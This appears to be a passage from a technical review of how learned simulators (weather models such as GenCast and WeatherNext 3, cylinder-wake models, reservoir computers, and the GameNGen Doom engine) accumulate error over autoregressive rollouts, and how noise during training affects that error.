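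A model can produce only a few forecasts per example during training, which distorts the score. With M forecasts, the usual estimate of the second term averages over all M² pairs, including each forecast paired with itself. Those self-pairs differ by zero, so the model gets too little credit for variety, only half the correct amount when M is two. The "fair" version of the score leaves these pairs out. But if three out of four forecasts are exactly right, the fair score is zero no matter how wrong the fourth is, because the fourth forecast's error and the credit for variety cancel.

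*AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes ECMWF's learned ensemble model, introduces an "almost fair" version that removes most of the first distortion and avoids the fault of the fair score. The model did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times in the medium range (up to about two weeks). For the weeks after that, its raw forecasts were also better, but the two models did about equally well once both were corrected for their systematic errors.

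Scoring each place separately ignores the pattern across places. In the example, an ensemble in which half the forecasts had a full storm in both towns and the other half had none would also score 10. FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM therefore apply the CRPS to waves across the globe as well as to individual places, so that the score also depends on the overall pattern. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that computes large-scale air flow from physical equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as clouds.

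### Drawing one future at a time

GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) calls it the first learned ensemble model to significantly outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at high resolution. Given the two previous states, GenCast starts from random noise and removes it in stages to produce one possible state for the next step, 12 hours later. It trains only on the next step, never on its own rollouts.

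Each noise-removal step also predicts an average, yet the final forecast is sharp. In the two-town example, a noisy picture might have 8 millimetres more rain in A than in B. If the noise has a standard deviation of 40 millimetres, this difference is weak evidence, and the best estimate is 22 millimetres in A and 18 in B. If the standard deviation is only 10, the same difference makes A the likely place, and the best estimate is 38 in A and 2 in B. As the noise falls, a chance difference from the early stages determines where the storm goes, and the last stages add the remaining detail.

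Both approaches restore the missing detail, but the detail doesn't always develop as it should. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran five-day, 50-member ensembles from four learned models and compared their wind energy at different scales with that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS, the operational version of AIFS-CRPS, all had realistic amounts of energy at small scales. NeuralGCM had too little energy in features smaller than about 600 kilometres, probably in part because its training loss left out the shortest waves.

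In the physics-based ensemble, energy at small scales fell over the five days as it moved to larger ones. In GenCast and AIFS-ENS, it built up. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because both models use noise that is independent at each point, whereas the other two use spatially correlated noise. Only NeuralGCM lost small-scale energy roughly as the physics-based ensemble did. All the forecasts started on the same day in June 2021, so the result may not hold for other weather, but it does show that a sharp forecast can still drift.

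Google's newest model, released in September 2026, addresses other weaknesses. According to *WeatherNext 3*, earlier learned models had coarser forecasts than the best physics-based ones and inherited any errors in the reconstructed weather they started from. WeatherNext 3 forecasts hourly, predicts surface conditions on a 0.1-degree grid (GraphCast's was 0.25 degrees) and also uses recent satellite data as input. It is trained partly on data from weather stations and satellite measurements of rain. Its rain forecasts were significantly better than those of earlier global models, and its temperature and humidity forecasts had smaller errors at stations not used in training. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) lists Search, Gemini and Maps among the products that use it.

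### Do learned models reproduce the butterfly effect?

In a simple chaotic system, small errors double at a steady rate, so each halving of the initial error extends the useful forecast by the same amount of time. In the atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest, mainly in storm clouds, and then spread to larger scales. Each further halving therefore gains less time than the last, and physics-based models suggest a limit of about two weeks. Meteorologists often reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this kind of limit.

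In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) introduced tiny disturbances into the learned model Pangu-Weather and found that it completely failed to reproduce their fast early growth. If the real atmosphere behaved this way, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. When the disturbances were as large as the current uncertainty about the weather, Pangu-Weather broadly agreed with physics-based models.

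Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the test on six models, with disturbances a thousandth the size of the current uncertainty. In their most detailed physics-based simulation, the squared differences between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Rounding errors and other numerical noise also caused faster growth at first in some learned models. In two of them, this faster growth disappeared when the model ran on an ordinary processor (CPU) instead of a graphics chip (GPU), which uses lower precision.

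| Model | Forecasts used in training | Fast early growth on a GPU | On a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 1 step | None | None |
| Aurora | Up to 2 steps | None | Not tested |
| FourCastNet 2 | Up to 2 steps | Weak | None |
| GraphCast | Up to 12 steps | Strong | Reduced |
| NeuralGCM | 5 days | Moderate | None |
| GenCast | 1 step | Weak | Not tested |

Training on rollouts doesn't explain the lack of fast early growth, since neither Pangu-Weather, trained on single steps, nor NeuralGCM, trained on five-day rollouts, showed it on a CPU. Blurring doesn't fully explain it either, since GenCast's forecasts are sharp and its weak early growth was also noise. Unlike the physics-based simulations, none of the models placed the growth in areas of rain.

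Selz and Craig think the most likely cause is the training data. The errors in reconstructed weather are about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in their test, so the data contain no information about how such small differences grow. The loss adds to the problem in all the models except GenCast. A model that predicts the average over all the real states consistent with a given reconstruction should give almost the same forecast for two almost identical inputs.

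Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also blame the data, but for leaving out the small, fast processes through which errors grow. They trained networks with the same design and squared-error loss on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network that read only the slow variables, at long time steps, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. In one that read all the variables at the shortest step, errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the real system, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the first network's.

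This is strong evidence that averaging under squared error isn't the main cause, because the loss never changed. Errors in reconstructed weather can't be the whole explanation either. The toy system has no such errors, and networks also missed the effect when trained on the output of a simplified climate model, which has none either.

The results also suggest that learned weather models are so accurate because they learn the average effect of small processes on large ones without following the small processes, so errors grow more slowly. The lower limit on sensitivity in chaotic systems still applies, but to the smoother system that the data describe. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for a forward version. Physical equations break down quickly when run backwards, because friction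 then amplifies errors instead of damping them.

Their test on a full weather model is less conclusive. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Tiny disturbances grew faster in the versions with shorter steps, and forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days with the one-hour step, compared with 9.3 days with the 24-hour step. But the one-hour version feeds its output back 24 times as often as the daily one and wasn't trained on its own rollouts, so the ordinary accumulation of one-step errors could explain some of the lost skill. The one-hour version also produced more fine detail than ERA5 contains, and its errors didn't grow fastest where it was raining. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this version shows the real butterfly effect.

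The missing effect seems to matter little for everyday forecasts at present. Sidik (2023) explains in *AI meets its match* that measurement errors are still so large that the growth of tiny disturbances is negligible by comparison. In the 2026 tests, differences between forecasts grew at about the same rate in all the models after two days, whether learned or physics-based. Selz and Craig caution that small disturbances may matter more in rare situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America or a tropical cyclone moving into cooler latitudes.

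## Vortex wakes and chaotic systems: where noise helps and where it does not

Unlike the weather, the flow behind a cylinder can repeat almost exactly. As fluid moves past the cylinder, swirls called vortices break away from alternating sides and drift downstream, forming a regular wake. In *Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes*, Samanta and Behera (2026) trained a model to predict such wakes and examined what kind of error its rollouts contain.

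The model's autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, reduces each snapshot of the flow from 24,576 numbers to four or eight. A recurrent network then predicts the next compressed state from the previous 20. It is trained by teacher forcing, but in the test it runs on its own predictions for about 530 steps, or roughly 30 cycles of the wake.

### An error in timing

Each compressed number rises and falls with the vortices, almost like a sine wave. A prediction can get the amplitude (the size of the swings) or the phase (the position in the cycle) wrong. Samanta and Behera measured the two errors separately for a round cylinder in fluids of three viscosities and for a square cylinder. Phase errors made up 97 to 98 percent of the rollout error in these four runs, and at least 95 percent when they retrained the networks from different random starting points. The amplitude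 was right to within 0.15 percent.

Suppose that the true value is A cos(2πft), where A is the amplitude and f the frequency, and that the model predicts A cos(2πft + φ), which is the same wave shifted by a phase φ. The error is then

−2A sin(φ/2) sin(2πft + φ/2).

The last factor swings between −1 and 1 during each cycle, so the largest error is 2A sin(φ/2). For a small φ in radians, this is almost exactly Aφ. A slip of 0.03 radians, or half a percent of a cycle, gives an error of 3 percent of the amplitude. If the slip reached half a cycle, the error would be 2A, twice that of a model that predicted no oscillation.

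In the experiments, the slip grew steadily and reached 0.02 to 0.03 radians by the end of the rollout, so the model's speed through the cycle was wrong by only one or two parts in 10,000.

One-step training does little to correct such an error, because the slip makes up well under 1 percent of the squared loss. In units where the oscillation has a typical size of 1, the typical one-step error was about 0.001, while the slip adds only about 0.00005 per step. But the slip has the same direction at every step, so it adds up, while other errors can cancel or fade.

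The speed error also varied by chance. Samanta and Behera trained 40 recurrent networks on the same data from different random starting points. All had nearly the same one-step error, but error grew 5.7-fold on average from the start of the rollout to the end, with a standard deviation of 4.0. None of the five properties they tested, including the one-step error, predicted which networks would drift most.

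An average error over the whole flow doesn't show whether a predicted wake is mistimed or misshapen. *ONE CYLinder* (Michel, Campos and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 450 simulated cylinder wakes. In addition to the average error, it scores the predicted drag and lift, the forces on the cylinder that oscillate with the vortices.

### Why noise left the timing error in place

Samanta and Behera then tested input noise on the round cylinder. They trained ten networks at each of four noise levels, from no noise to the level at which the one-step error began to rise. At every level, the rollout error still grew by a factor of six to eight on average. The speed error was, if anything, larger with noise. They did not test the pushforward trick, which might behave differently.

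Small input noise acts like a penalty on the model's sensitivity, and a wrong speed need not change the sensitivity at all. To see this, describe the state by its angle θ on a circle. The true step adds a fixed angle Ω, while the model adds a slightly different one:

θ → θ + Ω + δ.

Two states that start 0.01 radians apart are still 0.01 radians apart after the step, whatever the value of δ. The sensitivity is therefore exactly 1 at any speed, so the penalty is the same whether the speed is right or wrong. After k steps the slip is kδ, which is the linear growth seen in the wake.

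A model can't damp timing errors around the whole cycle. As the input angle goes once round the circle, the output angle must also go once round, so the average sensitivity of the output angle to the input angle is 1. A model that shrinks timing errors in one part of the cycle must therefore enlarge them in another. The average squared sensitivity is smallest when the sensitivity is 1 everywhere, as it is for a steady rotation at any speed. The flow itself contains no information about what the correct time is.

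If every training example lies on the cycle, however, a model can learn to correct errors that push the state slightly off it. *Walking the Score Manifold* (2026) does this by adding noise only at right angles to the path of the training data and correcting the targets so that the model returns states to the path. When trained on a single simulated flow, its model produced more stable 64-frame rollouts than versions trained without noise or with noise but uncorrected targets.

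Noise also helped in *A robust and stable hybrid neural network/finite element method for 2D flows* (2026), where a neural network corrects a coarse conventional solver. The method randomly disturbs the velocities in a more detailed solver as it generates the training data. That solver then brings the flow back to a physical state, so the data include examples of recovery, much like DART's demonstrations. The hybrid simulation had an instability, and the noise made its average flow more accurate. In Samanta and Behera's wake, the amplitude was already almost perfect, so noise had little error of this kind to remove.

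### Correcting the timing after the rollout

Because the slip grows at a steady rate, a single number for each compressed coordinate is enough to describe it. Samanta and Behera compare the first 150 steps of the rollout, about eight cycles, with true data and fit a straight line to the slip. If the slope is ω, the correction is

corrected phase at time t = predicted phase − ωt.

The correction leaves the amplitude unchanged and requires no retraining. Over the rest of the rollout, it reduced the error in the compressed state by an average of 41 to 71 percent across training runs, depending on the flow. In runs where a straight line fitted the slip reasonably well, the reduction was 74 to 80 percent. A poor fit is therefore an early sign that the correction may not work.

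The calibration window has to be long enough. For one network, the later error changed as follows:

| True data used for the correction | Change in later error |
|---|---|
| 25 steps | +257% |
| 50 steps | +9% |
| 75 steps | −59% |
| 100 steps | −76% |
| 150 steps | −83% |

Over 25 steps the slip is so small that slight errors in measuring the phase hide it. The fitted slope is then mostly noise, and the correction extends that error over the whole rollout.

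The gain was also smaller in the reconstructed flow, where the error fell by only 8 to 15 percent, because most of that error comes from the compression. Anyone who has eight cycles of true data could instead keep repeating the last one, which for the square cylinder reduced the error in the flow by 13.6 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for the correction. But repetition fails when the cycles change. Samanta and Behera made the speed of the incoming fluid vary slowly by 5 percent, so that no cycle matched the next. Repeating the last cycle then gave 31 times the error of the uncorrected model in the compressed state, while the timing correction still removed 49 percent of the error.

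Samanta and Behera list several limits. Their simulations are two-dimensional, although most of the wakes they studied would be three-dimensional in reality, and they tested only one kind of neural network. A simple formula made of fixed-frequency waves drifted in the same way, so the drift is probably not peculiar to that network. The correction can't start until the whole run has been predicted, and it needs a clear rhythm, which the wake lacked at the lowest viscosity they tried.

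### Noise in a chaotic system

A chaotic system never repeats exactly, but it keeps returning to a limited set of states, its attractor. The weather, for example, changes endlessly but never produces a tropical heatwave at the South Pole. A learned model can fail by leaving the attractor, an error that noise might prevent. Wikner, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics*, tested whether noise does so on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

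They used a reservoir computer, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed. At each step, its 500 nodes combine the current state of the system with their own previous values, so the network keeps a fading memory of earlier inputs. Training adjusts only the weights that turn the node values into a prediction, and linear regression finds these weights in one calculation.

For noise training, Wikner and colleagues added a random disturbance to every input and kept the true next state as the target. The noise that worked best had a standard deviation of only about 0.0002 times that of the data. Because the network has memory, noise in several inputs affects each prediction, just as several earlier errors affect each step of a rollout.

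They judged the rollouts in two ways:

- **Stability.** At each step, they compared the model's prediction with where the true equation would have gone from the same state. A rollout counted as stable if the difference, averaged over the run, was smaller than the system's average change in one step.
- **Accurate time.** They measured how long the rollout stayed close to the true trajectory, with an error below 20 percent of the average distance between two states on the attractor.

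The unit of time is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The stability test lasted 192 Lyapunov times.

| Training | Stable rollouts | Median accurate time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0 of 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on sensitivity to the latest input | 0 of 1,000 | 0.25 |
| Penalty on large weights | 565 of 1,000 | 0.71 |
| Both penalties | 1,000 of 1,000 | 2.88 |
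| Noise and a weak penalty on large weights | 1,000 of 1,000 | 4.24 |
| Penalty derived from noise, with the same kind of weight penalty | 1,000 of 1,000 | 4.27 |

Noise made the rollouts more stable and more accurate. The network was deliberately small, to make stability difficult, and a larger one might have needed the noise less.

Wikner and colleagues warn that the usual explanation of noise training is only heuristic, because a network that responds well to noisy inputs in training may still become unstable once it is fed its own output.

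### A penalty in place of the noise

The last row of the table replaces random noise with a fixed calculation, which Wikner and colleagues call Linearized Multi-Noise Training. Bishop's argument covers a model that reads one input, but a reservoir computer also carries the effects of earlier noise in its memory. If the noise is weak and independent at each step, the squared effects of the separate disturbances simply add up. The penalty is therefore

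β × average over j of Σₖ ‖∂(output at step j)/∂(input at step k)‖²,

where β is the variance of the noise and the sum covers the K most recent inputs. With K = 1, this is the ordinary penalty on sensitivity to the latest input. The memory turns out to matter:

| Recent inputs counted, K | Median accurate time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 4.04 |
| 4 | 4.27 |
| 5 | 4.27 |

With K = 4, the penalty matched noise training almost exactly, so most of noise's advantage over the ordinary sensitivity penalty came from the effect of earlier inputs.

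The penalty is also easier to tune. Each new noise level requires another pass of the training data through the network, whereas changing the penalty's strength only requires rescaling a stored matrix. Easy tuning is useful because the best forecasts came from settings close to the point where some rollouts became unstable. Stronger penalties made instability less likely but shortened the time over which forecasts stayed accurate. Computing the penalty from 20 of the 20,000 training states worked as well as using all of them.

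*Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026), which uses reservoir computers to detect anomalies, later changed the method. It feeds the network clean data, then adds noise to the recorded node values just before the regression, so training no longer includes the way noise passes through the network's memory. In a linear regression, such noise is on average equivalent to a penalty on large weights, and that penalty alone stabilized only 565 of the 1,000 rollouts in the earlier tests. The noise also has a different purpose here, which is to keep the regression from producing huge, unreliable weights when the recordings are noisy.

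*How more data can hurt* (2024) found that a related type of model could become unstable as its training data increased. A weight penalty of fixed strength has less effect as the number of examples grows, so its strength must increase too. Noise may avoid this problem because it disturbs every example, so the same level could work for any amount of data.

### Matching a trajectory or matching long-run statistics

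The best models in Wikner and colleagues' tests followed the true trajectory for only about 4.3 Lyapunov times, but their behavior stayed realistic for all 192 Lyapunov times of the test. No practical improvement could make the forecasts accurate for that long, because their initial relative error would have to be below 10⁻⁸³.

For longer runs, researchers compare statistics instead. Wikner and colleagues call these the system's climate and measure how strongly it oscillates at each frequency. The models trained with noise matched the true system almost perfectly. One unstable model stayed near the attractor but settled into a repeating cycle that the true system doesn't have. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) discards the first five Lyapunov times of each run, then directly compares 450,000 states from the model with 450,000 from an accurate solver.

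A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. The wake model's statistics are nearly perfect, because its vortices have the right size and almost the right frequency, but it gradually drifts out of phase with the true flow. Conversely, *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) concludes that a model can predict new data well and still have the wrong long-run statistics.

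In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) try to get both the statistics and the sensitivity right. For each state in the training data, their method finds a group of similar states and records how the group spreads out or contracts over the next few steps. The loss penalizes the model for moving or deforming the group differently. The method made the model's sensitivity much more accurate, and its long-run statistics remained competitive with those of methods designed to match such statistics.

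The accurate time is uncertain because it depends on which trajectory is treated as the truth. *What is non-hyperbolicity, that we should be mindful of it?* (2026) compares a reservoir computer with 1,000 slightly noisy runs of the true system, all started from the same state. The accurate time varied widely between runs, and the usual comparison with a single noise-free run overestimated the average. The test covered only two systems and one type of model, but it suggests that small differences in accurate time may mean little.

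### Predicting whether noise will help

A designer can measure in advance how much of a model's rollout error comes from excess sensitivity. In *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) record the model's one-step errors along a true trajectory, then calculate the total error that would result if the true system's sensitivity carried them forward. Dividing the actual rollout error by this figure gives the amplification ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the model carries its errors forward as the real system would, and a ratio of 6 means that its rollout error is six times as large as it would be with the real system's sensitivity.

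They measured this ratio after one Lyapunov time for 42 small networks trained on three chaotic equations, then trained the networks further with noise as large as their typical one-step error.

| Ratio before noise training | Networks whose error fell by more than 10% | Average error afterwards, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 or less | 1 of 17 | 0.95 |
| Between 1.25 and 4 | 3 of 14 | 0.87 |
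| 4 or more | 9 of 11 | 0.25 |

No network improved that much when trained further without noise, so the gains came from the noise. Bangera and Gupta chose the cutoffs after seeing the results, but nearby cutoffs gave similar results for their own method, which trains a network to match the true system's sensitivity. Calculating the ratio requires that sensitivity, which is rarely available for a system known only from measurements.

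For that method, they also found a simple rule for the size of the gain:

new rollout error/old rollout error ≈ c/ρ,

where ρ is the amplification ratio and c is the factor by which the one-step error changes. If the one-step error doubles, a network with a ratio of 6 still ends up with a third of its old rollout error, while one with a ratio of 1 ends up with twice as much.

The wake model probably belongs with the networks whose ratio is near 1, although Bangera and Gupta tested only chaotic systems. A real wake that is slightly ahead of schedule stays ahead by the same amount, and the model also preserves timing errors. Its rollout error grows because each step adds a little more timing error. For networks with a low ratio, Bangera and Gupta recommend improving one-step accuracy instead. For the wake model, this would have to mean improving the accuracy of the speed in particular, because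 overall one-step error did not predict how far a network would drift.

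## A neural version of Doom: noisy past frames with the noise level given

A learned model can simulate a video game in much the same way as a wake or the weather. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, trained a network called GameNGen on recordings of Doom, a shooting game from 1993. The network contains none of the game's code. It generates each frame from the previous 64 frames and the player's last 64 actions. It produces 20 frames a second, which is fast enough for a person to play, so ten minutes of play is a rollout of 12,000 steps.

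Valevski and colleagues trained GameNGen on 70 million examples from recordings of an automatic player learning the game by reinforcement learning. They recorded it from its first random moves onwards to cover different levels of skill. The past frames in these examples all come from the real game, so training on them is teacher forcing.

### How a diffusion model draws a frame

Like the weather model GenCast, GameNGen is a diffusion model, trained to remove noise. For each training example, the algorithm takes a real picture x, draws random noise ε with a standard deviation of 1 for every value in it, and mixes the two:

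noisy picture = √ā · x + √(1 − ā) · ε.

The number ā sets the noise level. Near 1, the picture is almost clean, and near 0, it is almost pure noise. The network reads the noisy picture and its noise level and estimates ε, and the loss is the squared error of that estimate. (GameNGen estimates a fixed combination of x and ε, which serves the same purpose.)

Suppose ā is 0.64, a pixel's value is 0.5 and its noise is 1. The noisy value is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network estimates the noise correctly, the program can recover the pixel as (1.0 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5.

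Drawing a new picture takes several steps:

1. The program starts with pure noise.
2. The network estimates the noise in the current picture.
3. The program removes part of it, which leaves a slightly less noisy picture.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 at lower and lower noise levels until the picture is clean.

Valevski and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that generates images from written descriptions, and replaced the text with the player's actions. An encoder compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels into four numbers. The network takes as input the encoded past frames and the noisy encoded new frame.

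Image generators usually need dozens of denoising steps, but GameNGen needs only four. Valevski and colleagues suggest that four are enough because Doom's frames look fairly alike and the past frames largely determine the next one. Each step takes 10 milliseconds and decoding the picture takes 10 more, so a frame takes 50 milliseconds and the game runs at 20 frames per second.

### Noise on the past frames

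In the method described so far, only the new frame is noisy, and the past frames are clean. During play, the model generates the past frames itself, so they contain its errors. Valevski and colleagues therefore also added noise to the encoded past frames in training. They chose the noise strength at random between 0 and 0.7, divided this range into ten levels, and gave the model the level as an extra input. The target was still the true next frame, as with the particle simulator's corrected target.

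The particle simulator was never given the noise level, and its training could make it damp real motion along with the noise. To see how providing the level helps, suppose that a value in the picture stays the same from one frame to the next and has a variance of 1 across the data. The noise has a standard deviation s, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.7. By the damping formula for the particle simulator, the best multiplier for a model that is given s is 1/(1 + s²). A model that isn't given s must use the same multiplier at every level, and the best choice is 1/(1 + the average of s²), or about 0.86.

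| Noise, s | Multiplier if the level is known | Squared error if known | Squared error if unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.109 | 0.110 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.329 | 0.382 |

The single multiplier is too low for clean frames and too high for very noisy ones. Even an error of 0.020 means a clean value fades by 14 percent per frame, so only 22 percent would remain after ten frames, or half a second of play. A model that takes the noise level as an input can learn to repair very noisy frames without damaging clean ones.

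A real network might be able to estimate the noise level from the frames, because each encoded frame contains 5,120 values and independent noise looks like grain, but the model's own errors may look different. Giving the level as an input also lets the designer choose, during play, how much the model should rely on its past frames.

Valevski and colleagues found that training with noise greatly improved rollouts even when they added no noise during play. The width of the noise levels may explain why the training helps even when the model is told that its past frames have no noise. If all ten levels are equally wide, the lowest covers noise from 0 to 0.07, so even the cleanest level includes small errors. By the same formula, noise in that range would lead the model to keep 99.8 percent of a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 6 percent of one with a standard deviation of 0.01.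 It would therefore remove small departures from what real frames look like and leave the rest of the picture almost unchanged.

### Where the idea came from

The method comes from *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation* (Ho, Saharia and colleagues, 2021), which is about generating single pictures. One diffusion model generates a small picture, a second enlarges it and adds detail, and a third may enlarge it again. The second model trains on real small pictures but receives generated ones in use, so even a chain of two models can suffer from exposure bias.

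Ho and colleagues measured quality by FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better. For 64 by 64 pixel pictures, a single model scored 2.35. A cascade that started from 16 by 16 pixels scored 6.02 without noise and 2.13 with strong noise added to the small picture.

In a larger experiment, Ho and colleagues gave the enlarging model the noise level as an input. They tested it on both generated and real small pictures, with noise levels on a scale from 0 to 4,000.

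| Noise level | FID from generated small pictures | FID from real small pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.71 | 0.76 |
| 251 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 751 | 1.48 | 0.95 |
| 1,501 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

Adding noise to the small pictures helped when they were generated and hurt when they were real. This is strong evidence that the noise reduces exposure bias, because a general improvement in the model would have helped in both cases. The noise hides wrong details in the generated picture, so the second model doesn't enlarge them. Too much noise also hides the correct details, which leaves the second model little to use.

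Ho and colleagues supplied the noise level so that they could train one network on every level and choose the best level afterwards without retraining. In their first tests at 128 and 256 pixels, however, noise made the results worse. They blurred half of the training inputs instead, which lowered the FID at 256 pixels from 7.26 to 6.18.

### What the noise did for the game

Valevski and colleagues trained a second version of GameNGen without noise on the past frames. Its picture quality fell quickly after 10 to 20 frames, or within a second of play. In one example the player stood still, so the model had to do little more than repeat the picture. The quality still collapsed after 20 to 30 frames. The version trained with noise did not deteriorate in this way.

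They also showed ten people short clips of the real game and the simulation side by side. The raters picked out the real game 58 percent of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60 percent with 3.2-second clips. With three-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play, they were right 50 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Three seconds is too short to notice that a room has changed since the player last visited it. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the simulation's weaknesses, could often identify the real game after a few seconds of play. The comparison between the two versions also doesn't show how much giving the model the noise level helped, since one version had both the noise and the noise level and the other had neither.

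Even with noise added in training, the simulation often diverged from the real game after a few steps of the same actions, mostly because small differences in the player's speed added up. This resembles the timing error in the cylinder wake, where every state looks right but its position in the cycle is slightly off. A frame from a slightly wrong place in a corridor is still realistic, so it contains no sign of an error to correct.

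Noise also can't supply information missing from the context, whose 64 frames cover just over three seconds at 20 frames per second. A longer context would probably not help much with this design. Judging from the reported picture quality, reading two past frames instead of one lowered the squared error by about 22 percent, but going from two to 64 lowered it by only another 7 percent.

Some facts, such as the player's health and ammunition, last longer because they stay on the screen. The model appears to guess others, such as inferring from the ammunition count that the enemies in an area are probably dead. But if the player keeps shooting at nothing, GameNGen may create an enemy, because the automatic player usually shot when enemies were present. The model treats an action as evidence about the world, much like the model in Ortega and colleagues' two-box example.

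The training data matter too. Valevski and colleagues trained another version on recordings of a player that pressed keys at random and so explored less of the game. On human play, its squared error was about 16 percent higher than the standard version's for the first frame, but about 65 percent higher after three seconds.

### Errors within a single picture

Generating one picture with a diffusion model is itself a rollout. In training, the network receives a real picture with exactly the right amount of noise added, but in use, after the first step, it receives a picture shaped by its own earlier estimates. GameNGen therefore runs a short rollout of four denoising steps inside each step of the longer rollout over frames.

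Ning, Sangineto and colleagues (2023), in *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, studied this inner rollout in image generators that use up to 1,000 steps. Their remedy adds a second random noise, ξ, to the network's input:

input = √ā · x + √(1 − ā) · (ε + 0.1ξ).

The target is still ε alone. Ning and colleagues found that if the network is instead trained to estimate all of a stronger noise, it does worse than with ordinary training. The network never receives the strength of the extra noise, so its estimate has to be a compromise. The combined noise has a variance of 1.01, so the best estimate of ε is the combined noise divided by 1.01, or 99 percent of it. The coasting particle's ideal multiplier was 0.990 for the same reason.

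To measure how errors accumulate, Ning and colleagues added noise to real pictures and had the model remove it. When this took 100 steps, the FID was 0.983 with ordinary training and 0.972 with extra noise in training. When it took 1,000 steps, the scores were 3.544 and 2.742. FID should rise somewhat even without accumulated errors, because the model has to generate more of the picture when there is more noise. The growing gap between the two models is therefore better evidence of accumulation than the rise itself.

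The next table gives the FID for pictures drawn from pure noise.

| Data and picture width | Ordinary training, 1,000 steps | Extra noise, 1,000 steps | Extra noise, 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 32 pixels | 2.99 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 3.60 | 2.87 | 3.57 |
| LSUN towers, 64 pixels | 3.39 | 2.68 | 2.95 |
| CelebA faces, 64 pixels | 1.60 | 1.31 | 2.67 |
| FFHQ faces, 128 pixels | 9.65 | 2.98 | 6.89 |

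On every dataset except CelebA, the model trained with extra noise did better in 80 steps than the ordinary model in 1,000. The extra noise added no time to each training update, and the models needed fewer updates. But all the pictures were small, and Ning and colleagues left larger ones to later work.

They chose the strength of 0.1 by trial, after measuring the model's errors. At any given step the errors were close to normally distributed, so random noise imitates them better here than it does for sand or text. The typical size of the errors changed from step to step. Matching the noise to that size would probably have worked better, but would have required training the model twice.

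Ning and colleagues also tested two other ways to make the network less sensitive to its input. A direct penalty on sensitivity lowered the FID on CIFAR10 from 2.99 to 2.80, and a penalty on large weights lowered it to 2.82, compared with 2.76 for noise. Similar gains are to be expected if noise acts as a penalty on sensitivity, as in Bishop's analysis. The direct penalty was too slow for larger datasets.

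### A separate noise level for each frame

In *Diffusion Forcing*, Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024) gave every frame in a video its own random noise level, including the frame the model is generating. Noise then works as a partial mask. A frame without noise is fully visible, a frame of pure noise is hidden, and a frame in between is partly visible. The model learns to restore each frame from any combination of noise levels, using only that frame and those before it.

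During a rollout, the model takes each finished frame back as input, and the program deliberately mislabels that frame as slightly noisy. The model has learned that frames with this label contain small errors, so it relies on them a little less than on perfect frames. GameNGen's wide lowest noise level may have the same effect by accident.

Chen and colleagues trained a small recurrent network in this way on videos of Minecraft and of a maze game. Its rollouts stayed stable for about 1,000 frames, much longer than its training sequences. The same network quickly diverged when they trained it with teacher forcing, or with one noise level for the whole sequence. They judged these rollouts by looking at examples.

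Chen and colleagues tested the labels more directly with a robot arm that had to swap an apple and an orange using a third, empty place, a task that requires remembering where each fruit started. The model succeeded in 80 percent of trials. When they put distractions in view or covered the camera, and labelled those images as noisy, it succeeded in 76 percent. A model that had to treat every image as correct succeeded in 48 percent. The label helps only if someone knows which images to distrust. This is easy with a covered camera but harder when the model has drawn a plausible but wrong frame.

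*Position* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which argues for building game engines on generated video, describes methods like Diffusion Forcing as widely used for generating game video. It also says that preventing drift over the length of a real game is still an open problem, as is memory, since players expect a building they saw ten minutes ago to still be there.

### Context noise in robot world models

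Robot researchers use similar models, often called world models, to predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action. They can then train a policy inside the model instead of on a real robot. Drift is a particular problem because the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors, for example by using a grip that works only in the generated video.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first frame of each run in the context and adds mild noise only to the more recent frames. The first frame can stay clean because it is always a real observation, and it keeps the layout and appearance of the scene from drifting. According to the paper, the noise prepares the model to take its own generated frames as input and makes it less likely to copy them.

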